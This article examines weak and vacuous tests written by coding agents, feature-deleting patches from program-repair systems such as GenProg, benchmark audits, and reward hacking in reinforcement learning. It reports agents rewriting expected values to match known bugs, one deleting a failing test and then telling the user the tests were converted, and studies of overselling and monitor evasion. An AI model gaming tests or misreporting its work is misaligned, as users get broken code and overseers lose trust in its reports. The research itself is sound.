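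Banik and colleagues found that maintainers were more likely to merge pull requests with strong tests, after adjusting for size, project popularity, agent, language and type of task. The odds of a merge (the chance of a merge divided by the chance of no merge) were 1.28 times as high for pull requests with a test patch in the top category as for those whose test patches were all weak. If a pull request with weak tests had a 60 per cent chance of being merged, a comparable one with the strongest tests would have about 66 per cent. Before adjustment, the merge rate was lower for pull requests in the top category, at 59.7 per cent against 72.6 per cent for those with only weak tests, but they also added 4.2 times as much code and went to more popular projects, where reviewers commented more. Some reviewers may read the tests and reward good ones, or good tests may tend to come with good code,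 and the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Why 80.2 per cent is too high

The headline figure overstates how many tests check nothing. Because Banik and colleagues searched only added lines, a patch that renames a variable in a file with fifty good assertions counts as having none. They acknowledge this and treat the results for new files as their strongest evidence. Pattern matching also misses checks inside helper functions, and a supporting file in a test folder can count as a test file even if it contains no tests. Classifying mocks and snapshots as weak matters much less, since moving both to the strong group changes the total by less than one percentage point.

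The data are also old for this field, covering agents active between December 2024 and July 2025. Codex made 65 per cent of the pull requests and had the lowest strong share in new files. There is also no human comparison, so it is hard to know whether 80.2 per cent is unusual.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that agents had helped to write with 95,759 that showed no trace of an agent. All came from the same 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. The study examined whole test functions instead of added lines. Among new tests, 6.4 per cent of those from agent-supported pull requests had no check of their own, compared with 10.6 per cent of those from people. Part of the gap may be because people more often put their checks in helper functions, which the count ignores.

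Both figures are far below 80.2 per cent, partly because the standard is lower. Any assertion counts, including `assert True`, as does a check that the code called a mock. The sample also excludes everything that maintainers rejected, although it is doubtful that they filtered out much. Half of the agent-supported pull requests were merged within 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the others. The typical project had only three contributors, so many people were probably merging their own work.

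The mix of projects can also distort such comparisons. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all the projects, the two groups changed test code almost equally often, in 60.1 and 59.4 per cent of pull requests. Within a typical project, and for changes of equal size, the figures were 55.0 per cent with agents and 45.8 per cent without. Pooling hid this difference because agents were more common in projects that tested less.

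In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) made a pooled comparison of assertion strength in Python test files, classing 88.1 per cent of people's assertions and 85.4 per cent of agents' as strong. They concede that a direct comparison is invalid because their tool could not parse the plain `assert` statements used with pytest, a popular testing framework. The tool recognised assertions in only 1,730 of 24,941 human files and 4,046 of an equal number of agent files. The most obvious kind of empty test, a line such as `assert True`, is itself a plain `assert` statement, so the percentages provide very little information about such tests.

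Other comparisons are mixed. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of two assertions in agents' tests and one in people's across nine TypeScript projects. It excludes a tenth project because people had removed or rewritten all of its agent-written tests by the latest release, which suggests that the remaining sample favours tests good enough to survive. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of agents' test commits (saved sets of changes) added mocks, compared with 28 per cent of other test commits in the same projects. A test with too many mocks can pass while the real components fail to work together, and one project instructs agents never to mock anything. In Java, though, Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in mocking.

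Tests with good assertions can also miss the change they accompany. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents changed both code and tests. The agents' tests raised coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9 per cent of these pull requests in Java and 22.5 per cent in Python. Existing tests may already have covered some of the changes, but across all the Python pull requests, existing tests ran only 27.0 per cent of the changed lines.

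### Tests that still pass on an empty function

Searching tests for assertions cannot show whether those assertions check anything. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) ran the tests instead. They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three current agents write new ones. They asked the agents for a suite that a maintainer would accept and forbade tests that assert nothing.

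To find empty tests, the researchers replaced the body of each function with a stub that does nothing. In Python, the stub simply returns `None`, the language's value for "nothing". The vacuous-test rate is the share of tests that pass on the real code and still pass on the stubs. Applied to the shop's discount function and an invented customer lookup, it works like this:

| Assertion | Real code | Stub | Vacuous? |
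|---|---|---|---|
| `assert True` | passes | passes | yes |
| `assert bulk_price(100, 10) is not None` | passes | fails | no |
| `assert bulk_price(100, 10) == 90` | passes | fails | no |
| `assert find_customer("nobody") is None` | passes | passes | yes |

The vacuous-test rate detects only the emptiest tests and includes some false alarms. The second assertion accepts any price but does not count as vacuous, because the stub returns no price. The fourth is a sensible test of what happens when a customer doesn't exist, but it counts as vacuous because the stub happens to give the right answer.

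The table shows the averages, with mutation scores written as fractions. Large projects have between 5,000 and 10,000 lines of code.

| Who wrote the tests | Vacuous-test rate | Mutation score | Mutation score, large projects | Tests per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 0.135 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 299 |
| Cursor (Cursor-Grok-4.6) | 0.123 | 0.776 | 0.647 | 162 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.081 | 0.724 | 0.546 | 47 |
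| People | 0.107 | 0.625 | 0.566 | 263 |

About one in nine human-written tests was vacuous, and the agents' average rate was almost the same. The agents' rate was an estimated half a percentage point lower, with a confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher. All three agents had higher mutation scores than people overall, though Codex did not on large projects.

Claude Code had both the highest vacuous-test rate and the highest mutation score. Both are possible because the mutation score measures how many planted bugs the whole suite catches, so vacuous tests do not lower it if other tests catch the bugs. Claude Code wrote many small tests, covering 2.2 lines each on average, compared with 8.5 for people and 11.6 for Codex. Its vacuous tests take time to run and maintain, but they are less dangerous than a vacuous test on its own because the rest of the suite still caught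 most of the bugs.

Codex had the fewest vacuous tests in this study but the lowest share of strong checks in the earlier one by Banik and colleagues. The underlying model had changed between the two studies, and the instructions in this one explicitly asked for assertions that could fail. The results therefore show what agents can do when asked for good tests, which may be better than what they do when a user asks for a feature and never mentions testing. The human baseline may also be low, since Pasternak and colleagues note that companies often have more mature test suites than the open-source projects they used.

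### Expected values changed to match the code

Average scores can hide individual tests that protect a bug. Pasternak and colleagues also read the records of 675 Codex runs on 225 of the projects, including the model's reasoning. In 75 runs (11.1 per cent), the final suite kept at least one faulty oracle, meaning a check that treated a recognised error as correct, accepted whatever the code did with malformed input, or was too weak to test the intended property after the model had loosened it.

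In one run, a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². The model noted the error in its reasoning, but then wrote a test requiring a circle of radius 2 to have an area of 8π, twice the correct value. It finished with 104 passing tests.

In another run, the agent tested a river-depth function that was supposed to report a clear error when inputs were missing. Its first test expected that error and failed, because the program crashed while trying to subtract one missing value from another. The agent had probably found a bug, but it rewrote the test to expect the crash, and the suite passed.

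The instructions help to explain both cases. They prohibited changes to the code under test and told the agent to stop once the whole suite passed, so an ordinary test for the correct area would have failed and kept the agent from finishing. As with CoverUp's repair loop, changing the expected value was an easy way to finish. But the instructions did not require a wrong test. The agent could have left out the area check or used pytest's expected-failure marker, which records a known bug without making the suite fail.

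These are percentages of runs, and a run with one faulty test can also contain a hundred sound ones. They also come from one model in one agent, because the researchers had no comparable reasoning records for Claude Code or Cursor.

### Whether agents' tests help them solve tasks

Agents also write tests for their own use while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Models that wrote more tests did not tend to solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4 per cent of tasks and solved 71.8 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model, created them in 83.6 per cent and solved 74.4 per cent.

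Differences between models could have many causes, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of the models. They asked two to write new test files and two not to:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
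| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

Input tokens are the units of text that a model reads, and they account for much of the cost. None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the tests were useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss of six points would matter. The models could also still run the project's existing tests or try out code without saving a test file. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

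The files' contents suggest that many were not meant as lasting tests. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 5 assertions and 20 statements that print a value, and prints outnumbered assertions for all five models whose files Chen and colleagues analysed. Printing a result is a reasonable way to see what a program does while fixing it. But if the agent leaves a file that only prints in a pull request, it becomes a test that fails only if the code crashes. Some of the patches without assertions in Banik and colleagues' sample may have started this way, though nobody has checked.

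SWE-bench Verified also gives agents no reason to improve these files. It scores only the final fix, so a good test does not directly raise an agent's score, and there is no penalty for leaving an empty one behind.

### A deleted test reported as converted

An agent can also make the checks pass by removing a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check whether parts of a program work together. The agent could not get one test to work, so it deleted it. It mentioned the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user that the integration tests had been converted and put a green tick beside the claim. A user who read only the summary would have had no reason to look for the missing test.

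The example comes from a study by Transluce, a research organisation that examines the behaviour of AI systems. The study covered about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session against detailed written criteria for "overselling", which means making the work sound more complete or certain than it is, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening monitoring or review without permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

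In SWE-chat, 1.8 per cent of sessions judged for overselling (roughly 86 of 4,788) contained severe cases, and 1.9 per cent of sessions contained severe monitor evasion. In Transluce's own sessions the rates were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. The gap may reflect different users, tasks or models, and Zhang warns against comparing models because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The rates cover every kind of overselling and evasion, so they do not show how often agents delete tests. At the SWE-chat rate, severe overselling would be rare for a single user but would occur many times across millions of sessions.

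### How far the informal measure explains weak tests

Weak tests are common in agents' work, but the better comparisons don't show that people write fewer of them. The informal measure could still be a cause, because people also want passing checks and a quick merge, and that pressure could lead both people and agents to write weak tests. To show that it does, researchers would have to change what counts as finished and keep everything else the same, and few of these studies come close to doing that.

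Banik and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents more for code that looks plausible, such as a well-formed test file, than for working out what a program should do. This may be right, but they had no information about the agents' training and could not see the prompts that led to the pull requests. A user who asked for a quick prototype may not have wanted serious tests.

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a study of how agents update existing tests after code changes, offers more direct evidence that they follow the pass-or-fail signal. The agents ran the suite, fixed whatever failed and ran it again. This worked for tests that the change had broken, but the agents missed stale tests, which still pass although they do not check the new behaviour. In one case, a test removed line breaks from the output before comparing it, so it kept passing after a formatting change and the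 agent did not update it. Milanese and colleagues found a compatible pattern in real projects, where agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than human ones but modified existing tests less often. However, stale tests are hard for anyone to find, so an agent might miss them even if its instructions rewarded finding them.

Pasternak and colleagues came closest to changing the condition for finishing. On 41 projects, they told Codex to work out expected values independently of the code's output, never to change one merely to match that output, and to consult a coverage report before stopping. Line coverage rose from 92.2 to 96.4 per cent and the mutation score from 70.0 to 73.6 per cent, while the vacuous-test rate fell only from 3.9 to 3.6 per cent. The study compared one run with the average of three and changed several instructions at once, so it cannot show which of them helped.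 Codex also still had to finish with a passing suite, so the experiment did not test what it would have written about the circle if a failing test for a known bug had counted as success.

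## Program repair systems that fixed bugs by deleting features

Automated program repair systems change code until it passes tests that people supply, whereas the agents in the previous two sections wrote tests for existing code. GenProg, which researchers in Virginia and New Mexico developed between about 2009 and 2013, was one of the first systems to repair large, real programs this way. It made random changes to a faulty program, without using a language model, and favoured the versions that passed more tests.

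### How GenProg searched for a patch

The method, as Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) describe it in *GenProg*, needs a faulty program, a few tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. It then works as follows:

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements (single instructions) each test reaches. It concentrates its changes on statements that only the failing test reaches.
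2. It creates a population of 40 variants of the program. To change a statement, it deletes it, inserts a copy of another statement after it or swaps the two, with equal probability. The copies come from the same program, so GenProg never writes new code.
3. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes a score called fitness. A variant earns one point for each originally passing test that it still passes and ten points for passing the test that exposes the bug. A variant that does not compile scores zero.
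4. It picks 20 variants as parents, favouring high scores, combines parts of them into new variants and makes further random changes.
5. It stops when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations.
6. It removes every change that makes no difference to the test results. What remains is the patch.

One early subject was nullhttpd, a small web server. Attackers could crash it or take it over with a POST request, the kind that submits data such as a web form, if they gave the data a negative length. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's makers, recalled in the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that the team began with five tests of normal use and one of the attack. GenProg's patch removed POST requests altogether. The published weights show why this was enough:

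| Version of the server | Fitness with five normal tests | Fitness with a sixth, an ordinary POST request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 |
| POST requests removed | 15 | 15 |
| Length check added | 15 | 16 |

With five tests, removing the feature and repairing it both get the top score. Removal is also easier to find by chance, because a repair requires GenProg to copy the right code to the right place. Weimer reports that a sixth test led to a high-quality repair. In the published version, the patch sends POST data through another part of the server that already checks the length.

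### Tests that an empty program could pass

Weimer's talk contains several similar stories, some of which Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) retell in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers. In each case the patch met the test's literal condition:

| What the test checked | What GenProg produced | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| The output of a sorting program is in order | A program that always returns an empty list | The output has the same items as the input |
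| The output matches the file `trusted-output.txt` | A program that deletes that file and outputs nothing | The trusted file still exists |
| The program stays within a limit on processor time | A program that sleeps forever | The program finishes |
| The exit status is zero, after the test software discards some of its bits | A program that always crashes | The discarded bits, which record a crash |

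The sorting test would look something like this in Python:

```python
def test_sort():
    result = sort_numbers([3, 1, 2])
    for i in range(len(result) - 1):
        assert result[i] <= result[i + 1]
```

An empty result passes the test because the loop never runs, so no assertion is checked. The lists `[1]` and `[5, 5, 5]` also pass. Replacing the loop with `assert result == [1, 2, 3]` would rule out all three.

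Deleting the target files was a different kind of failure, because it changed the scoring itself. According to Lehman and colleagues, once one variant had deleted them, the comparison gave every variant in the population a perfect score. Following Sutton and Barto's rule that an agent must not be able to alter its own reward would have prevented this, but GenProg ran its variants where they could reach the files.

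Weimer advises developers to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. For instance, a test that only searches the output for a forbidden word will pass if there is no output. Pasternak and colleagues automated a similar check in 2026 by running every test against stubs to find vacuous ones.

### Five correct patches out of 414

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches. They checked whether each patched program produced the correct output on the test inputs, then studied the patches that passed. They did the same for two related systems: RSRepair, which replaces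 evolution with random search, and AE, which uses no randomness.

| System | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed by what amounts to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column includes patches that insert a `return` or `exit` statement, since these make the program skip the code that follows.

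GenProg accepted 304 patches that did not produce the right output even on the tests' own inputs. Most of the test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and 137 of the 155 libtiff patches gave wrong results. The test script for the programming language PHP was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the test script, and the software around the script wrongly counted some crashes as passes.

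The other wrong patches passed because the tests covered too little. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made every test pass. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff and so reopened a known security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. That patch is a harmful optimum, as defined in the first section, because most users would be safer with the original bug.

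Deleting code was sometimes the right fix. GenProg's five correct patches, which covered two bugs, were all deletions. The six passing patches that made more complicated changes were all wrong.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It makes a condition always true or always false, inserts a `return`, or deletes a statement or block. It tries these edits in a fixed order and accepts a patch if the program gives correct output on every test input. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

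Kali also serves as a kind of control experiment because it has no population, inheritance or random variation. It produced the same sort of patch, so GenProg's evolutionary search cannot have caused the deletions. The systems all judged patches by tests, and the edits available to them made deletion easy. None of them had intentions, or beliefs about what the software was for. Lehman and colleagues jokingly credit evolution with "creative mischief", but also note that it lacks foresight and intentionality. Given the available edits, scoring patches by tests is enough to explain why these systems produced and accepted wrong ones.

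Weak tests do not explain why the repair systems found so few correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. GenProg's limited range of edits was part of the problem. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could do so for only three of those 20. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most bugs had a single failing test and fitness stayed flat until a variant passed it. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 bugs in Java programs, where extra generated tests changed the patches but seldom turned a wrong patch into a correct one.

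GenProg's makers have since argued, in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), that deletion should be judged less harshly. They describe a patch to openldap, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop and thereby limited requests to 127 kinds of tag. The server defines only 30, so users would not notice the limit. Another patch closed a security hole in PHP by disabling one kind of text replacement. When the team replayed 12,000 past requests, the share with a different response was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Losing a rarely used feature may be worthwhile if an attack is under way and no engineer is available. But the fitness score did not measure how often people used a feature, so GenProg could not distinguish such a case from the gzip patch.

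### What held-out tests can detect

The usual remedy is to hold out some tests, so that the system cannot use them while it produces a patch. A patch that merely fits the visible tests is likely to fail the held-out ones. In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to 956 faulty programs from an introductory programming course. Each of the six assignments had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to run every branch of a model solution.

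When GenProg repaired programs using the instructor's tests, its median patch passed 83.3 per cent of the held-out tests. The median for RSRepair, then called TSPRepair, was 67 per cent. Patches were worse when the visible tests covered less. If a program had passed most of the visible tests before the repair, the patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

Smith and colleagues then swapped the two test sets, so that GenProg repaired programs against the generated tests. Its patches did much worse on the held-out tests, even though the generated tests covered every branch of the model solution. Students also fitted their programs to the instructor's tests, although they saw only how many they passed. On average, their final versions did negligibly worse on the held-out tests than GenProg's patches.

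Held-out tests are a reliable check on patches only if the repair system doesn't use them in its search. Qi and colleagues wrote extra tests that exposed every wrong patch, but after those tests became part of GenProg's fitness score, GenProg produced 13 new wrong patches that passed them.

Failing a held-out test also does not show why the code is wrong. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents visible tests of individual features and holds out tests that combine those features. The leading agents all score near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the held-out ones, and smaller models show a larger gap. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) rejects that inference and counts a solution as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. The objection seems right,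 since a programmer who overlooks how two features interact would produce the same gap. The gap still matters to someone deciding whether to use the code, whatever its cause.

### Wrong patches that pass current benchmarks

Coding agents cannot see the tests that determine their scores on SWE-bench and its successors, but some wrong patches still pass. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified that ran all of a project's available tests, not just those the benchmark had selected, and found that 7.8 per cent of passing patches were wrong.

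*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, covering 4,487 passing attempts by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on five benchmarks. For each attempt, an auditing agent lists what the task description requires, looks for requirements that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must pass on the benchmark's reference solution and fail on the attempt. A second agent checks that the description calls for the tested behaviour. An attempt counts as refuted if it fails at least one test that survives this check.

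| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

The overall rate depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the refuted attempts. DeepSWE uses handwritten tests to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects, so its high rate is surprising. This may be partly because its tasks are long. An agent given many requirements has more chances to miss one, and a single miss is enough for refutation. The 34.4 per cent is therefore a rate of incomplete or incorrect work, not of cheating. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, found a similar mixture in 100 patches that had passed only the original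 tests, of which 47 per cent contained logic errors and 35 per cent were incomplete fixes.

Audits can also be too strict. In SWE-ABS, 53 of the 500 strengthened test suites required details specific to the reference patch. Yao and colleagues guard against this with the second agent and with a rule for requirements that the description only implies: if most models skip such a requirement, they blame the description. The boundary between a faulty attempt and an overly strict test is still uncertain. On three of the benchmarks, a less intensive version of the audit, which reuses each new test on every attempt at the same task, refuted 1,863 attempts, while the full audit refuted 1,265. Only about 916 attempts were refuted by both. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. The audit can also miss faults because it discards any test that the reference solution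 fails.

One refuted attempt resembles the old feature deletions. The task was to make Navidrome, a music server, track each album's image files, which required a new database column. The only graded test checked that a folder scan listed `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scanning code but never created the column, so the server could not store the scan results. Navidrome's existing database tests failed on the patch, but the benchmark did not run them.

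GenProg ran the graded tests on every variant, so they steered its search. GPT-5.6 Sol could not see the graded test, which means that the test failed to catch the omission but cannot have prompted it during the task. (Training on other test results could have encouraged such habits, a possibility that a later section takes up.)

Another case, from the online book catalogue Open Library, is harder to classify. The task was to write a function that moves readers' notes from one record to another and reports how many moves failed because of a conflict. Whenever any conflict occurred, GPT-5.6 Sol's code abandoned the whole update, including notes it could have moved, and returned the constant 1. This matched the graded test, which contained exactly one conflict. The benchmark restores its own test file before scoring, which prevents a model from gaining anything by editing the test but doesn't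 detect a constant that happens to match. Yao and colleagues classify the case as reward hacking but make no claim about the model's intent. The task description mentioned recording "one failure", and a reader could take it to permit cancelling the whole update.

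## A boat-racing agent that scored higher by not finishing

Researchers often use a video game's built-in score to train and compare reinforcement learning agents. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI did this with a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and the result became a standard example of reward hacking.

### Circles in a lagoon

As Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

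The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each turn to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored more than a boat could by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent more than human players. The post does not describe those players, who may have been trying to win the race, so the 20 per cent difference does not measure racing skill.

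OpenAI did not publish the point values, so this example uses invented numbers to show when circling scores higher than finishing. Suppose completing the course takes 100 seconds and earns 1,000 points, including all the targets on the way, while one loop of the lagoon takes 6 seconds and earns 30 points. The race ends when the boat crosses the line or the time runs out. Circling scores higher when the points per loop, multiplied by the number of loops the boat has time for, exceed the total for completing the course. Here that takes 34 loops, or 204 seconds, since 34 × 30 = 1,020.

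| Time limit | Loops available | Points for circling | Points for finishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 20 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 204 seconds | 34 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| 300 seconds | 50 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

In this example, the boat earns points twice as fast on the course as in the lagoon, but it stops earning once it finishes. With 300 seconds, it could score even higher by circling 33 times and then completing the course, for a total of 1,990. A large bonus for finishing would make that plan better than circling forever, but it would still reward delay. Awarding points for each target only once would remove that reward, because the lagoon would then be worth at most 30 points. Like the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again, the boat earns points repeatedly for something the designer wanted done once.

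Whether the result was a failure depends on what OpenAI wanted from the game. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that for someone developing learning algorithms, an agent that exploits a loophole is a good sign, because it has found a new way to achieve its stated objective. By that standard the boat did well. But OpenAI had chosen the game to measure how well agents raced, and the behaviour that scored highest was not good racing. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A flaw in a measure can therefore go unnoticed until agents improve.

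### A bicycle that earned points for approaching its goal

Researchers sometimes reward an agent for intermediate progress as well as for finishing, a practice called reward shaping. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never reach the end by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from.

One of the best-known failures of reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Balancing alone did not need shaping. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article on that stage, describes how the agent observed the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was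 a penalty for falling over, and on average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

An agent learning to ride a bicycle falls early and often, so it can learn a lot from a penalty for falling. It learns much less from a reward for reaching a distant goal, because it will rarely get there by wandering at random. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but they did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

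Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns one point (an invented rate) for each metre it moves closer. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes it about 60 metres towards the goal, which earns 60 points, and then 60 metres back, which loses none. After 17 laps it is back where it started with 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would get for riding straight to the goal. With an added reward for arriving, the agent could still score more by circling, but it would need more laps.

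### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The obvious remedy is to charge the agent for losing ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a precise version of this idea works for any task. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the usual reward plus a bonus:

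F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. The theorem is that adding this bonus does not change which policies are best.

The proof can use a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to:

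[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task continues forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual convention of setting every final state's potential to zero. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

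Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a short line of states. Each step costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The naive bonus pays 3 points for each step towards the goal. The potential-based bonus uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so it also pays 3 for a step forward but charges 3 for a step back. The table shows what the bicycle earns by going one step forward and then one step back:

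| Move | No bonus | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Whole loop | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The agent gains a point from every loop with the naive bonus, so it always scores higher by putting off the goal. With the potential-based bonus, it loses 2 points per loop, the same as with no bonus.

The γ in the formula matters when later rewards count for less. Suppose two states have potentials of 0 and 3, and γ is 0.9. The step forward earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The step back brings a penalty of 3, which counts as 2.7 because it comes one step later, so the two cancel. If the designer left γ out of the formula, the step forward would earn 3 while the penalty for the step back would still count as 2.7. Each loop would then give a net gain of 0.3, before any penalty for the steps themselves.

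Mistakes like this are still possible in current work. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that its generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. It also warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs or delayed finishing.

A potential-based bonus does not have to add up to zero around every loop, as Bahrpeyma stresses, but this does no harm. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is again 0.9. An agent that stands still 10 metres away receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that could reach the goal in one step would receive 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 points at once and nothing afterwards. The bonus favours neither behaviour, so which one scores higher depends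 on the task's own reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from adding a potential-based bonus, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, no change of this general kind is safe without further assumptions about the task. *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem and explains that for any bonus without the potential-based form, there is some task in which no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular tasks. A bonus for passing a checkpoint once might work well in a given race, but the designer would have to check.

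The theorem also does not guarantee that a bonus will speed up learning, which is the reason for adding one. That depends on the choice of Φ. Klassen suggests making Φ approximate the best return the agent could get from each state. Bahrpeyma cites a result by Eric Wiewiora that helps to explain why. For a simple learner that keeps a table of estimated values, adding a potential-based bonus has essentially the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of zero. Φ therefore acts as a first guess, which can save time if it is good and can be corrected through experience if it is bad.

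### A bad hint or a wrong goal

The guarantee is that even misleading hints won't change which policy is best under the original reward. If that reward is wrong, the best policy under it will still be the wrong one.

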